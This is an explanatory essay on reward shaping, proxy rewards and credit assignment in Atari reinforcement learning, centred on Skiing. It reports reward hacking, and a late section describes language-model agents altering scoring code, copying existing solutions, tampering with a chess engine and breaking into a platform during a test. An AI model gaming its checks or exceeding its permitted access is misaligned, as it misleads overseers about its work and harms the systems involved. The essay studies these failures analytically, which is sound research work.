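If the potential is the distance covered, a skier halfway down a 1,000-unit course must advance more than 5.05 units in one step to get a positive added reward. A skier who moves 2 units gets −3.02. If the potential is minus the distance left, the same 2-unit step earns 6.98, but standing still earns 5. Subtracting 1,000 from the first potential gives the second, and this adds 10 points to the reward on every step. Both versions preserve the best policies, but an untrained agent would be penalized for small movements under the first and rewarded for standing still under the second.

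Müller and Kudenko propose choosing the shift deliberately. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential in every state except the final ones adds b to the reward on every step except the last. They choose b so that it cancels the game's usual step reward and allows for the agent's starting estimates:

b = (1 − γ) × starting Q − usual step reward

For Skiing with γ = 0.99 and starting estimates of zero, b would be 6.67, which cancels the time penalty. The potential would be 667 lower in every state before the finish, so the agent would get an extra 667 points for reaching the finish, but also for running out of time. This could again draw an untrained agent towards stalling.

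Changing the scale can't replace this shift. In a game that pays 1 point at the goal and nothing elsewhere, suppose the estimates start at zero and the potential just before the goal is 3. The last step then earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent first learns to avoid the goal. The potential there has to stay below 1 to prevent this. The incentive to finish has to come from the game's own reward, not from shaping.

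The experiments mostly support the formula. On a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal, agents reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b had the recommended value. When agents lost a point at each step, those with the recommended shift learned very fast in some runs and not at all in others. In both cases the potential described the route to the goal perfectly, which designers can rarely achieve.

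Müller and Kudenko then trained DQN agents ten times with each shift on two standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out of a valley. The agent loses a point per step and has 200 steps. The potential was the car's speed, so the agent earned added reward for gaining speed but not for keeping it. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and they did best with b = 1, which cancels the step penalty. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and earns a point per step. It learned faster with shifts of zero or below than without shaping, but hardly learned with positive shifts.

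Mountain Car, like Skiing, has a constant time penalty and a time limit, but its episodes are much shorter and it has no gates. The result therefore shows that the shift matters for a neural network too, but not which shift would work in Skiing.

### Learned potentials in Atari games

For most Atari games, nobody has written a good potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of a state's value, multiplied by a constant η (eta), as that state's potential. This potential changes throughout training and requires no knowledge of the game. Adding the method to an existing program requires changing one line of code.

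The shaping method was tested with DQN on 40 Atari games, for 10 million steps per run and five runs per setting. The median human-normalised score rose from 45% without shaping to 60% with it. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, including five where they more than doubled, and fell in six others.

The counts for individual games probably overstate the benefit. For each game, Adamczyk and colleagues compared DQN with the best of six values of η, chosen using the same scores. Even if shaping had no effect, the best of six noisy averages would often beat a single one. Choosing η on some runs and measuring the improvement on others would give a fairer estimate. Across all games, an η of about 2 worked best.

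That value is also far outside the range where the method provably converges, so the proof doesn't explain the Atari results. The proof, which applies to tables of values, requires η to be between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With the γ of 0.99 used for Atari, the upper limit is about 0.005, and the best setting was roughly 400 times that. On a small grid with γ = 0.8, values about three times the limit still worked and cut the number of updates by around 20%.

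Part of the gain may come from larger updates rather than better credit assignment. Adamczyk and colleagues show that in the simplest form of TD learning, their method has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. With η = 2, the agent would learn as if its learning rate were three times as high. The match isn't exact for DQN, which learns action values, but comparing the method with DQN at several learning rates would show how much of the improvement comes from larger updates.

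The Atari agents also trained on game rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1. Potential-based shaping can preserve the best policies for these clipped rewards, but not for the original game rewards where the two differ. In Skiing, an agent trained on clipped game rewards would have no incentive to pass through the gates, even with a perfect potential.

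## When the added reward becomes the goal

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies, but the added rewards that worked in Skiing don't have that exact form. When an added reward isn't potential-based, an agent can get better at collecting it while getting worse at the game, like the skier that stopped between the flags. A similar problem can occur without an added reward, because a game's own score can differ from what people want the player to do.

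### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a substitute for what the designer wants, and an agent can increase it without advancing the designer's aim. Designers use proxies when the real aim is hard to measure or hard to learn from. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommendation system meant to improve its users' well-being. Engineers can't easily measure well-being, so they train the system on clicks or viewing time.

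Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly at what the designer wanted. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely whether or not the designer intended it.

Two other failures are easy to confuse with the added reward becoming the goal. An agent may learn too slowly from a correct reward, or it may score well under a correct reward by learning a shortcut that works only in its training conditions. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation.

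| Failure | Return on the training reward | Designer's goal during training | Designer's goal when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Low | Not met | Not met |
| Reward hacking | High | Not met | Not met |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | Met | Not met |

A low game score alone doesn't show whether an agent is learning slowly or reward hacking. When a low discount factor rewards stalling, the discounted return is a proxy for the game score, so an agent that stalls its skier is reward hacking even without an added reward. Wang and Ueda's DQN agent had failed to learn, since it had no such incentive to stall.

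### The shortcut in Pong

Pong's reward matches the game's goal of winning rallies, but Delfosse and colleagues found an agent that largely ignored the ball. In the decision tree they extracted from it, the moves depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. The researchers recorded both positions every ten frames while a random agent played for 100,000 frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between them. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle easier to follow than the ball.

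In ordinary play, following the opponent's paddle earns about as much as following the ball, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the ball. The researchers separated the two strategies by changing the game after training. In one version the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in another it stops moving after returning the ball. With the opponent hidden, the agents fell to about the level of random play, whether they received images or lists of objects.

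Importance maps, a common way of checking an agent, highlight the parts of an image that affect the agent's choices. Here they highlighted the ball and both paddles, but did not show that the agent would fail without the opponent's paddle.

When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it could play both the ordinary game and the version with the opponent hidden. The closeness reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. So an added reward can help even when the game's own reward is correct.

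*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* repeated the test with several kinds of input. The highest possible score is 21.

| Input | Ordinary game | Opponent stops moving | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 21.00 | −4.38 | – |
| Objects in their original appearance | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Boxes coloured by type of object | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
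| A separate image for each type of object | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| List of objects | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The agent with the list of objects lost almost every point in both changed versions. Agents that saw objects on a blank background did much better, although they could still see the opponent in training. The paper suggests this is because image networks respond mainly to things that are close together, as the ball and the agent's paddle are when they meet. However, the agents with white boxes had a range of −2 to 20 when the opponent stopped moving, so removing the background didn't reliably prevent the shortcut.

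According to the same paper, earlier work found that agents trained directly on the changed versions do as well as agents trained on ordinary Pong. The low scores therefore come from what the agents learned in ordinary Pong, not from the changed versions being harder.

Delfosse and colleagues describe a similar shortcut that other researchers found in CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When those researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

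### Collecting the same reward repeatedly

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose the bicycle rides in circles with a radius of 30 metres, the goal is far away, and the agent earns a point for every metre it gets closer but loses none for moving away. Half of each lap takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and the other half takes it 60 metres further away, so the agent earns 60 points per lap. Under a progress reward, the two halves would cancel out and the agent would earn nothing.

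Riding straight for 188 metres would earn 188 points, about three times as much as one lap. Circling therefore earns reward more slowly at first, but Randløv and Alstrøm noted that circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle. An agent that is still learning to balance may find them easier than a straight line. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, the ride ends there and rewards are not discounted, circling also earns more in total than the direct route after 17 laps.

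OpenAI reported a similar loop in 2016 in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers used the game's own score as a proxy for racing well and added no other reward. The game gives points for hitting targets, and the agent scored more by circling through three of them than by finishing the race.

Rewards written by language models can contain the same fault. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) shows rewards that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs from floor to floor to reach her captured joey. One reward gives 0.1 whenever she moves up and subtracts nothing when she moves down, so an agent could keep collecting it by going up and down the same ladder. Another gives 0.2 for every step she spends exactly at the position of a bell, so three steps there give more than the 0.5 points for a piece of fruit.

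These faults make it possible for an agent to collect rewards by looping, though it may find something better to do. Agents have looped in Kangaroo even under the game's ordinary score. Pan and colleagues cite a 2019 report of agents that repeated a route for small rewards in Kangaroo, Elevator Action and Bank Heist.

### Rewards learned from people

A designer can train a model to predict what people want instead of writing a reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on people's choices between clips of play and on demonstrations by expert players. The agent then trained on the model's predictions. Because the games were Atari games, the researchers could check the results against the game score, which they treated as the true reward.

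In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder on its way to a key. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent, trained on a learned reward, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The reward model gave points in states that usually come before success, so the agent could keep collecting points for as long as it stayed on the ladder, while it could complete the level only once.

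Even a small subgoal reward can cause this. With γ = 0.99, one point on every step forever is worth 100 points, so the agent would give up a single reward of 50 for reaching the goal. At this discount factor, a subgoal reward of just over 1% of the final reward per step is enough to keep the agent at the subgoal. The same predictions would be harmless if used as the potential in the exact shaping formula.

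In Private Eye, a detective game, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* treats this as a different fault from the ladder case, where the reward model rewarded a useful step too often, because here the model seems to have given points for failed attempts that almost caught the suspect.

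Pan and colleagues report that Ibarz's team also froze the reward model and kept training the agent. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent eventually got a high predicted score but a low actual one. People who are still comparing new examples of play can mark down behaviour that exploits the model, but a frozen model keeps rewarding it.

### Kangaroo and the choice of goal

Delfosse and colleagues argue that Kangaroo's own score is a faulty reward. They cite the game's documentation, which says the mother is trying to reach her joey, held by monkeys on the top floor. But punching monkeys earns more points over a game than climbing to the joey, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

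The researchers added a reward for progress. They describe it as based on the distance to the joey, but the published code instead rewards the kangaroo for moving right on two of the four floors, left on the other two, and up. This route-based reward is a better guide than straight-line distance, which would penalize the kangaroo for walking away from the joey to reach a ladder.

Walking 100 pixels in the correct direction earns 100 points, while climbing the 48 pixels to the next floor earns 9.6. Moving back loses the same number of points, so the agent can't gain by pacing or by going up and down one ladder. But if ladders joined the same two floors at both ends, the agent could earn points by walking right on the lower floor, climbing up, walking left on the upper floor and climbing down. *JAXtari* (2026), a faster reimplementation of Atari games, has an option that adds a fourth ladder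 to each level. Depending on its position, this ladder could let the agent earn points by circling, even if the reward works well without it.

The guided agents completed the level in 100% of tests. Delfosse and colleagues write that the unguided agents didn't complete it. The game scores are less clear.

| Agent | Game score | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, clipped rewards, v4 | 13,297 | 444% |
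| PPO, earlier result | 9,929 | 331% |
| Object-based, guided | 4,050 | 134% |
| *Human reference* | 3,035 | 100% |
| Object-based, unguided | 2,777 | 91% |
| PPO, unclipped rewards, v5 | 790 | 25% |
| *Random play* | 52 | 0% |

The guided agent scored about 1,270 points more than the unguided one. If the unguided agent had been exploiting the score successfully, it should have scored higher than the guided one. It may have settled on punching before it learned a higher-scoring way to play, which would be a failure of learning as well as a sign of a poor reward.

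The PPO agent with clipped rewards scored more than three times as much as the guided agent. If it earned those points by punching monkeys and never reached the joey, it would be the best evidence that scoring points can conflict with rescuing the joey. Delfosse and colleagues' completion test appears to cover only the v5 agents, so it is unclear whether this happened.

*HackAtari* instead attributes the punching to the joey being harder to reach. Agents learned to reach the joey in a variant without monkeys, but that variant removes both the points for punching monkeys and the danger they pose, so the result fits either explanation. An option in JAXtari that penalizes punching could help distinguish the two explanations, because the monkeys would still be in the way.

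The progress reward may not fully explain the 100% completion rate. Delfosse and colleagues also limited the guided agent to the two nearest objects and cut its actions from 18 to 8. They removed every action that combined the punch button with a direction, so the agent could still punch but not while moving. A fair test would give both agents the same inputs and actions and change only the reward.

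Whether the score is a proxy depends on what the designer wants. *OCAtari* describes the object of the game as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the joey. The PPO agent has the highest score in the table, 13,297, but the guided agent has the best documented result for rescuing the joey. A designer who wants a rescue without punching would need yet another reward.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

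Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For policies A and B, this means

proxy return of A > proxy return of B, but true return of A < true return of B

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. The paper illustrates this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The numbers below are the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen.

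| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Policies in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

A proxy can leave out a room or ignore differences between rooms, as long as the missing details together don't matter more than any single detail it keeps.

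This safety disappears when the robot can act at random. In the first row, cleaning the kitchen earns no proxy reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time gets an average true reward of 1.5 and an average proxy reward of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 under both, so the robot with the higher true reward has the lower proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose the best policy gets 100 under both rewards, the worst gets 0, and a third policy gets 40 under the proxy and 60 under the true reward. A policy that flips a coin at the start to choose between following the best policy and the worst averages 50 under both rewards. That is better than the third policy under the proxy but worse under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A pair avoids this only if every policy falls the same fraction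 of the way from worst to best under both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The coin has to apply to the whole episode, but the paper proves the same result for policies that choose using only the current state. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a range of policies that includes small changes in action probabilities. Under these assumptions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid this result. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it keeps the ranking.

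The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never act at random. In that case, there is always a useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward but can't be hacked, though the designer still has to find it.

By this standard, the gate bonus in Skiing is hackable. Without discounting, a run that passes all 20 gates in 200 seconds earns more bonuses than one that passes 19 gates in 35 seconds, but its game score is −20,000 rather than −4,000. Yet the agents trained on this bonus beat the human reference score. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward needn't lead to hacking. Under the definition, a reward is hackable if any change in behavior would raise it while lowering the true reward, however unlikely training is to find that change.

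### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less demanding standard, based on a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

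In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally. An agent controlling some of the cars learned to block the ramp onto a highway, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramp unable to move. The true return fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

The paper also proves a lower limit on how much the true return improves:

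true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Here r is the correlation, and each improvement is measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. D measures how far the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy return improves by 1. If D is 1, the true return must improve by at least 0.5. If D is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true return could fall. The formula applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does, and it becomes less useful the more the agent's behaviour changes.

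Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, including the traffic simulation. In each one, the proxy correlated with the true reward, but training on the proxy alone led to a lower true return than the base policy's. The definition therefore fits known cases of reward hacking, but the results don't measure how common such cases are, because the researchers chose environments where they expected hacking.

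With random play as the base policy, the definition classifies the Skiing results sensibly. A stalled agent scores about −30,000, which is worse than random play, while Delfosse and colleagues' guided agent scores far better. But the correlation condition fits delayed rewards poorly. Skiing's step penalties don't depend on the gates, so a gate bonus would have almost no step-by-step correlation with the game's reward, even though the bonus works very well. To use the definition here, a designer would first have to apply each gate's penalty when the skier misses it.

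### Do stronger agents exploit proxies more?

An agent can exploit a faulty reward only if it can find a way to do so and carry it out. Pan and colleagues tested whether stronger agents do this more often. They built nine faulty proxy rewards for four tasks: traffic control, epidemic response, insulin treatment and the Atari game River Raid. They measured strength mainly by the size of the agent's network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

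The true return fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it fell suddenly as networks grew. In the traffic task, smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the drop.

An agent's capability depends on more than its size, so the researchers also varied how precisely agents could act and how much they could observe. Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true return while the proxy return stayed about the same. Better information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic task.

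The River Raid results were mixed. The player flies a plane over a river and gets points for destroying enemies. In one test, Pan and colleagues made surviving and flying smoothly the true goal, but trained agents on a proxy reward that penalized jerky movement too little. Larger networks didn't do worse, but with longer training the true return rose at first and then fell while the proxy return kept rising.

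In the other test, the agents earned reward for staying alive and lost some for shooting, while the game score counted as the true reward. Larger networks scored higher even though shooting earns points, because they flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so, like a stalled skier, they went nowhere, but they survived without shooting.

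Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxy rewards to be faulty, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often proxy rewards fail. Which ones count as failures also depends on their choice of true reward. In the insulin task, they trained the agent to reduce health risk but judged it by the cost of treatment, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse with the same kind of simulator, treating the patient's health as the true goal and a reward that prioritized saving money as the proxy.

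A strong correlation between proxy and true returns didn't prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues compared the two returns over 30 runs of each agent and found that they usually rose and fell together, even for agents that had exploited the proxy. An agent's better runs can score higher on both rewards even if all of its runs have lower true returns than a weaker agent's. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that optimising a proxy too far is likely to reduce the true return across a wide range of environments and rewards.

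### Imperfect rewards that work

Many faulty rewards still produce good agents. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no drop in the true return as networks grew. In Skiing, the gate bonus leaves out the game's time penalty, but it still led to better scores than the human reference. The cases below suggest one reason why some faulty rewards work and others don't.

| Task | Reward | Can the agent keep collecting it without progress? | Result |
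|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Riding towards the goal, no penalty for riding away | Yes | Rode in circles |
| CoastRunners | Points for targets | Yes | Circled through three targets |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learned from people | Yes | Stayed on the ladder |
| Skiing | Closeness to the flags | Yes | Stopped in a gate |
| Skiing | Bonus for each gate | No | Beat the human reference score |
| Kangaroo | Progress along the route | No, with the usual ladders | Completed the level |

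Rewards that an agent can collect only by moving forward worked well in both games. A designer can often check whether a reward meets this condition before training by working out what the agent would earn by standing still or moving in circles.

That check wouldn't have caught the traffic case, which wasn't a simple loop. The agent raised average speed by sacrificing the journeys of drivers on the ramp, which the proxy didn't measure. The gate bonus has a similar gap because it leaves out the time penalty, but discounting already gives the skier a reason to hurry. Had the agent trained without discounting, it would have had much less reason to finish quickly.

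The harm from a faulty reward also depends on the agent's abilities. A fault may be harmless while the agent is too weak to exploit it, then become serious with a larger network or longer training. A good result in Skiing therefore supports the gate bonus for agents like those tested. It offers less assurance about an agent that could find a bug in the game, such as a way to change the gate counter without passing a gate.

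### Language-model agents

Developers train language models on human ratings, ratings by other models and automatic tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats all three as proxies for what developers want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models had changed scoring code or copied existing solutions in programming and research tasks. In another 2025 study, Palisade Research asked models to beat a stronger chess program, and some tried to modify or delete the program instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In each case, models sought success in ways the testers hadn't intended. But a test score isn't necessarily the reward a model trained on, so these reports alone don't show which training rewards produced the behaviour.

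## Assigning credit without hand-made rewards

Writing an added reward takes knowledge of the game, and a mistake can lead an agent to stop in a gate or ride in circles. Researchers have also trained agents to ski without an added reward. Some raised the discount factor until the penalty at the finish mattered at the top of the hill. Others trained a second model to identify which steps had earned the final reward, then rewarded the agent at those steps. The best of these agents matched or beat the human reference score, but they trained on at least five times as many frames as the agents with the gate bonus.

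### Choosing the discount factor automatically

For Agent57, Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight for NGU's reward for unfamiliar situations. With the highest discount factor, γ = 0.9999, a penalty 500 steps away keeps 95% of its size.

At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one of the 32 policies. It is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler looking for the best machine has to keep trying the others while mostly playing the one that has paid best so far. Agent57's algorithm compares average scores over recent episodes only, because a policy that did badly early in training may have improved since. During training, it picks a policy at random half the time.

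The bandit chooses which policy plays by comparing undiscounted game scores, though each policy still trains on discounted rewards. This is important in Skiing, where a policy with γ = 0.99 may stall. A stalled run scores so low that the bandit will favor any policy that reaches the finish. Badia and colleagues report that in Skiing the bandit settled on a high discount factor soon after the agent began to learn.

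Their other results suggest that this choice accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the bandit and higher discount factors for it to choose from raised the score of NGU with separate networks from −19,818 to −4,279. R2D2 with a bandit but no novelty reward scored slightly higher than the full Agent57. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs, but it provides no evidence that Skiing needs NGU's extra exploration.

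A fixed discount factor of 0.9999 also worked well for R2D2 in Skiing, but Badia and colleagues found that using it in all 57 games made training very unstable and lowered the final scores. The bandit avoids this problem by choosing the discount factor separately for each game.

Agent57 still needed a lot of practice to pass the human reference. It did so in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing, the last game, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. Badia and colleagues attribute this to the more variable returns that come with a high discount factor.

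*Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (Kapturowski, Campos, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) started from Agent57 and reduced the experience needed to beat the human reference in all 57 games by a factor of 200, from 78 billion frames to about 390 million. Since the 57 games include Skiing, the new agent, MEME, must have scored better than the human reference of −4,337 there.

### A loss that stays stable with a long horizon

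C-DQN, which Wang and Ueda published in 2021, addresses the unstable value estimates that probably made DQN stall in Skiing.

DQN calculates its targets with an older copy of its network and refreshes that copy every few thousand steps. The targets stay fixed between refreshes, which makes training steadier, but they all change at once when the copy is refreshed, and the loss can jump. If the loss keeps jumping higher, the value estimates diverge.

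C-DQN calculates two errors for every step, one with the older copy of the network and one with the current network, and trains on the larger. Suppose the reward is −7, γ is 1, and the current network estimates an action's value at −3,000. The older copy estimates the best next-state value at −2,900, which gives a target of −2,907 and an error of 93. The current network estimates it at −3,100, which gives a target of −3,107 and an error of 107, so C-DQN trains on the current network's error.

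| | Target | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older copy | −7 − 2,900 = −2,907 | 93 | 8,649 |
| Current network | −7 − 3,100 = −3,107 | −107 | 11,449 |

DQN would train on a squared error of 8,649. When the program refreshes the older copy, the two networks become identical and that error rises to 11,449. C-DQN already used 11,449, so its loss doesn't change. If the older copy had given the larger error, C-DQN's loss would have fallen at the refresh, so a refresh can't raise it in either case.

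This guarantee covers the loss on a fixed set of experience, not the quality of the policy. Wang and Ueda also point out that C-DQN may settle on slightly wrong values in games with random events. They tested it without sticky actions, so Skiing was almost free of randomness. Sticky actions would be a harder test.

C-DQN's best single result in Skiing was about −3,350, which is 78 points below the listed optimum and about 350 better than its average. According to Wang and Ueda, C-DQN used less than 0.1% of Agent57's computation. It trained for 200 million frames (50 million steps of four frames each), about 0.26% of the frames Agent57 needed to pass the human score.

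Wang and Ueda say that this comparison isn't fair. Their program sets the discount factor, γ, by estimating how often rewards appear during the first 50,000 steps of random play. They tuned a constant in that calculation so that γ came out near 1 − 1/5000, or 0.9998, which suits Skiing. Agent57 had to find a suitable value with a method that also worked for 56 other games.

Training was also unstable, despite the stable loss. Scores in Skiing fluctuated so much that the researchers didn't test the final agents. Instead, they saved a copy every 10,000 steps, picked the three with the best training scores, played 400 games with each to choose one, and then played 400 new games for the published score. The new games keep lucky scores during selection from inflating the result, but someone who stopped training after 50 million steps and used the final agent could get a much worse one. A lower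 learning rate made the scores steadier, but the agents often got stuck with poor policies and their final scores were worse.

A long horizon helps less when rewards are hard to find. In Venture, where the player searches rooms full of monsters for treasure, C-DQN scored 893 points, compared with a human reference score of 1,188. In Private Eye, it scored 14,730, and the human reference was 69,571.

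### Moving the final reward to earlier steps

Raising the discount factor leaves the penalty at the finish but makes the agent take it into account from further away. RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards), a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the penalty instead.

RUDDER trains a recurrent network, which reads an episode one step at a time and remembers earlier steps, to predict the total the episode will end with. It learns from completed episodes, where the total is known. The agent's reward for each step is then the change in the prediction:

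new reward = prediction after the step − prediction before the step

On the last step, the actual total takes the place of the prediction, so that any remaining error goes into the final reward.

The example below follows a four-step ski run with two gates and leaves out the time penalties. On average, the agent misses each gate half the time and loses 500 points per miss, so an average run loses 500 points. Once the skier has turned away from a gate, the chance of missing it is 90%. The prediction before the run is set to zero.

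| Step | What happens | Game's reward | Predicted total | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run begins | 0 | −500 | −500 |
| 2 | The skier turns away from the first gate | 0 | −700 | −200 |
| 3 | The skier misses the first gate | 0 | −750 | −50 |
| 4 | The skier passes the second gate and finishes | −500 | −500 (actual) | +250 |
| Total | | −500 | | −500 |

The game gives −500 at the end, which could make the agent less likely to repeat any of the four actions. With the new rewards, the turn away from the gate loses 200 points at once and the successful pass gains 250. Every run begins with the same −500, so that reward doesn't favour any action.

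Because the predictions in this table are exact averages, the rewards still to come average zero. After step 3, for example, the skier is equally likely to pass the second gate (+250) or miss it (−250). Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this average is zero at every step if the rewards equal the differences between successive Q-values. The agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward, without waiting for the end of the run.

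This removes the noise that the other gates add to the final total. But the predictor must learn each gate's effect from the same noisy totals. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that this is an easier problem because it is supervised learning, in which deep networks are good at finding patterns, and because the predictor doesn't build its estimates on other estimates as TD learning does. Skiing should be a favourable case because the screen shows the number of gates not yet passed.

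### Why equal totals preserve the best policies

For any episode, RUDDER's rewards add up to the same total as the game's rewards. Each policy therefore has the same average total under both, so the policies rank in the same order. This holds even when the network's predictions are poor. If the network had predicted +1,000 after step 3, step 3 would have earned 1,700 points and the last step would have lost 1,500, and the total would still be −500. Poor predictions slow learning but don't change which policies are best.

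The argument applies only without discounting (γ = 1), which Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume. With γ = 0.99, moving a distant penalty to the present greatly increases its weight. This changes the discounted return even though the undiscounted total stays the same, and it can make stalling more attractive, as happens when a designer penalizes each missed gate immediately.

RUDDER is closely related to potential-based shaping. If γ = 1 and the potential is the predicted total, set to zero before the run and at the finish, then adding the change in potential to the game's own reward gives the new rewards in the table: −500, −200, −50 and −500 + 750 = 250. Unlike an ordinary potential, the prediction can depend on the whole history of the run, but the best policies stay the same because every episode's total is unchanged.

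Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that shaping with a fixed potential keeps the original delayed reward, so learning can still be extremely slow. In the example, the potential cancels the delay because it matches the expected total at every step. A hand-written potential, such as the distance to the next gate, rarely matches it, so some of the delayed reward is left over. RUDDER's main advantage is therefore that it learns the potential from the agent's own experience.

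The agent may still not find one of these policies. The predictor and the policy change together, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the two may converge to a suboptimal combination.

The RUDDER paper reports that, on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD methods and reward shaping, and significantly faster than Monte Carlo methods. In Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO raised scores, most clearly where rewards are delayed. The paper's first version reported that RUDDER, with much less training, greatly improved on the best earlier result in Bowling and beat Rainbow and several other agents in Venture. Rainbow is a weak baseline in Venture, where Wang and Ueda list its score as 5.5 points.

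An agent can also do well in these two games without moving the game's rewards. Agent57 later scored 251 in Bowling and 2,624 in Venture this way, well above the human references of 161 and 1,188.

### Synthetic returns

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) also trains a model to find the steps behind a late reward, but the model predicts the reward at each step instead of the episode's total. It stores a description of every state the agent has visited in the episode and combines them as follows:

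predicted reward now = b(current state) + g(current state) × (c(state 1) + c(state 2) + …)

The three functions b, g and c are small neural networks. The output of b is a baseline, the part of the reward that the current state alone explains. The output of c is an earlier state's contribution to the present reward, and the output of g, which lies between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter for that reward. In Skiing, g should be close to 1 at the finish and close to 0 everywhere else.

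Suppose an agent misses half of the 20 gates on average, so the baseline predicts a gate penalty of 5,000 points at the finish. In one run it misses only three gates and loses 1,500 points, 3,500 fewer than predicted. Contributions of +250 for each gate passed and −250 for each gate missed would account for this difference, because 17 × 250 − 3 × 250 = 3,500.

Once the model has learned these contributions, the agent can receive c as a reward as soon as it enters a state. The paper calls this reward a synthetic return. The agent trains on

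reward = α × synthetic return + β × game's reward

where α and β are weights that the researchers choose.

The method worked as intended in simple tests. In one, the agent moved a paddle to catch 20 falling balls and found out only at the end how many it had caught. With synthetic returns, it learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps, while the same agent without them averaged 13 after 200 million. The synthetic return rose sharply at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss. In another test, the agent passed through three rooms. It could pick up a key in the first, collect rewards in the second, and open a door in the third if it had the key. Only the agent with synthetic returns learned to pick up the key reliably.

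For Skiing, the researchers added the method to IMPALA, an agent that learns from many copies of the game running in parallel, and used a discount factor of only 0.99. The best runs reached the human reference score in under 1.5 billion steps, while IMPALA alone failed to learn. These runs set β, the weight on the game's reward, to 0, which worked best. The agent therefore trained only on the synthetic returns, though the model that produced them still learned from the game's reward.

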